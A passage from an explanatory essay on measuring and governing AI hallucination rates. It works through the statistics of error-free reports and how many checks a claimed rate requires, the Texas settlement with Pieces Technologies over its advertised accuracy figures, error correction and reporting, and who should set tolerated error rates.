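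Later methods deal with part of this. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2024) developed a version whose guarantee can hold separately for different groups of questions, such as medical topics. It can also give a weaker guarantee for a particular answer when a strong one would mean deleting most of the text. But all methods still need data. By the rule above, a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 test questions with no wrong answers.

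### One error in a long document

A low error rate per claim can still produce many faulty documents. If a report makes 200 claims, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one such report in five will contain an error.

| Errors per claim | Reports of 200 claims with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% |
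| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99% |

A law firm that wants 99% of its 200-claim reports to be free of errors therefore needs an error rate of at most about one in 20,000 claims. Gates make this easier by reducing the number of claims that can go wrong. If a program reliably checks 150 of the 200 claims, and each of the other 50 has a 99.9% chance of being correct, about 95% of the reports will contain no errors.

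Topaz's audit found invented references in one in 277 papers. If each paper has 40 references, and each affected paper contains one invented reference, the same arithmetic gives a rate of about one in 11,000 references. The papers already comfortably meet a target of 99% being free of invented references, though few readers would call that rate of fake sources acceptable.

Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misreads one clause of a contract may make several false statements about it. At one error per 1,000 claims, the 200-claim reports contain 0.2 errors each on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only about 5% of the reports would contain any. A company should therefore measure the share of faulty documents rather than calculate it from the rate per claim.

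Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) applied conformal prediction to hallucination. Their system splits an answer into separate claims and deletes the least certain ones until the chance that all the remaining claims are correct reaches a chosen level. In their experiments, they could guarantee 80% to 90% and keep most of the text. Reaching 99% would probably mean deleting much more.

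A target for the share of documents with no errors rewards short documents. At one error per 1,000 claims, 99% of ten-claim memos contain no errors, but a memo that short may leave out a risk that could ruin the deal. Such a target also counts a report with one wrong postcode the same as a report with an invented precedent. Harvey's legal benchmark avoids both problems by requiring completeness and counting only material hallucinations.

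### How many checks a promise needs

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes AI that summarizes hospital patients' records. Its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and that of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company over his office's allegations that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this and paid nothing.

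Whoever was right, we can calculate how much evidence such a claim needs. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Someone who checks n outputs and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To support "less than 1 per 100,000", Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checks without a severe error, or about 474,000 with one.

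If a doctor takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. The rule also assumes that the doctor notices every error. If she misses half of them, 300,000 clean checks support only a rate below 1 in 50,000. A program could check the summaries faster, but someone would have to measure how many errors it misses.

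Pieces Technologies had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty to check. If it met its advertised limit of one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, up to 54 of them would still have contained one. Earlier, when it announced its first million summaries, the company said it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Showing that would take about 3 million checks, three times the number of summaries it had written by then.

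These figures assume that the rate is measured per summary. If it were measured per statement, and each summary contained 30 statements, 10,000 summaries would be enough for the 300,000 checks, but the same rate would allow 30 times as many errors per summary. "Severe" also needs a definition. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports Pieces's reply that it had spent several years developing its own classification because the industry had none. That is a fair point, but using its own classification also meant that hospitals couldn't compare the advertised rate with anyone else's.

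The settlement addressed this problem. For five years, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes these terms, which don't require any particular number of checks. But if the checks found no errors, a hospital that knows how many were done can divide 3 by that number to get an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate.

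A standard of proof this strict favors large companies, and a new version of the model may need a new set of checks. A small company can save money by promising less. After 3,000 checks with no errors, it can advertise an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and hospitals can decide whether that is good enough for their patients.

### Disclosing, correcting and recording errors

Norman and colleagues compare published error rates to the side effects listed with a medicine. They want the rates to come from open tests that experts in the field help design from the start, a lesson they say they learned "the hard way" when they built a test with medical and political questions. The Texas settlement similarly requires Pieces to tell its customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. But those customers are hospitals, so patients whose records the AI summarizes may never see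 the warning, and they couldn't do much about it if they did.

Correcting errors is more useful to the people they affect. OpenAI published its mathematics papers with rules for revising them, and the three it withdrew carry notices that explain the gap in the argument. OpenAI had tracked which results relied on the faulty paper, so it could withdraw the other two as well. By contrast, newspapers in Maier's study corrected fewer than 2% of the stories that contained errors.

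A chatbot's errors are harder to correct because each answer goes to one person, who may close the window a minute later. To warn everyone who received a false answer, the company would have to store and search their conversations, which many users would reasonably dislike. But if a hospital keeps its AI summaries and the supplier discovers that one version of its program mixed up two drugs, the hospital can find the affected summaries and tell the doctors.

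This works only if somebody records the errors. A useful record would include the output, the harm, the cause and the fix, so that others could see whether the same error happened again. Companies have a reason not to keep one, because it could be used in court to show that they knew about a problem. Aviation has partly solved this by letting American pilots report their own mistakes to a NASA program, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't penalize them for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar program for AI would have to deny protection to companies that deliberately conceal errors, and it shouldn't stop victims from suing.

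### Who sets the rate and who bears the harm

A company that sets its own tolerated error rate will weigh its own costs. In the drug-dose example, a wrong answer costs $50,000, but the patient bears nearly all of that. If the company expects to lose only $50 in business from a wrong dose and $20 from giving no answer, it will check only when the risk of error exceeds 5/(50 − 20), or 17%, instead of 0.01%. Liability would bring the two thresholds closer together if enough victims sued.

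Regulators could set the rate instead, but they know less about the technology, and the EU's AI Act gives them only the vague phrase "appropriate level". Doctors and pharmacists know how much harm a wrong dose does, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a patient should accept for a faster or cheaper service. Patients should have a say in that, and so should people in groups the system works less well for, since an acceptable average can hide a high error rate for them.

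Whoever sets the acceptable error rate, some people will still be harmed. If one dose in 10,000 is wrong, a system that recommends a million doses a year will get 100 wrong. At $50,000 of harm per error, the total is $5 million a year. A fund that collected $5 per dose could compensate all 100 patients without asking whether the company had been careless, much as New Zealand compensates patients for injuries from medical treatment. If hospitals would stop using the system at that price, its benefits were probably never worth the harm. But money can't compensate a patient who dies, which is a reason to set the rate lower than the costs alone would suggest.
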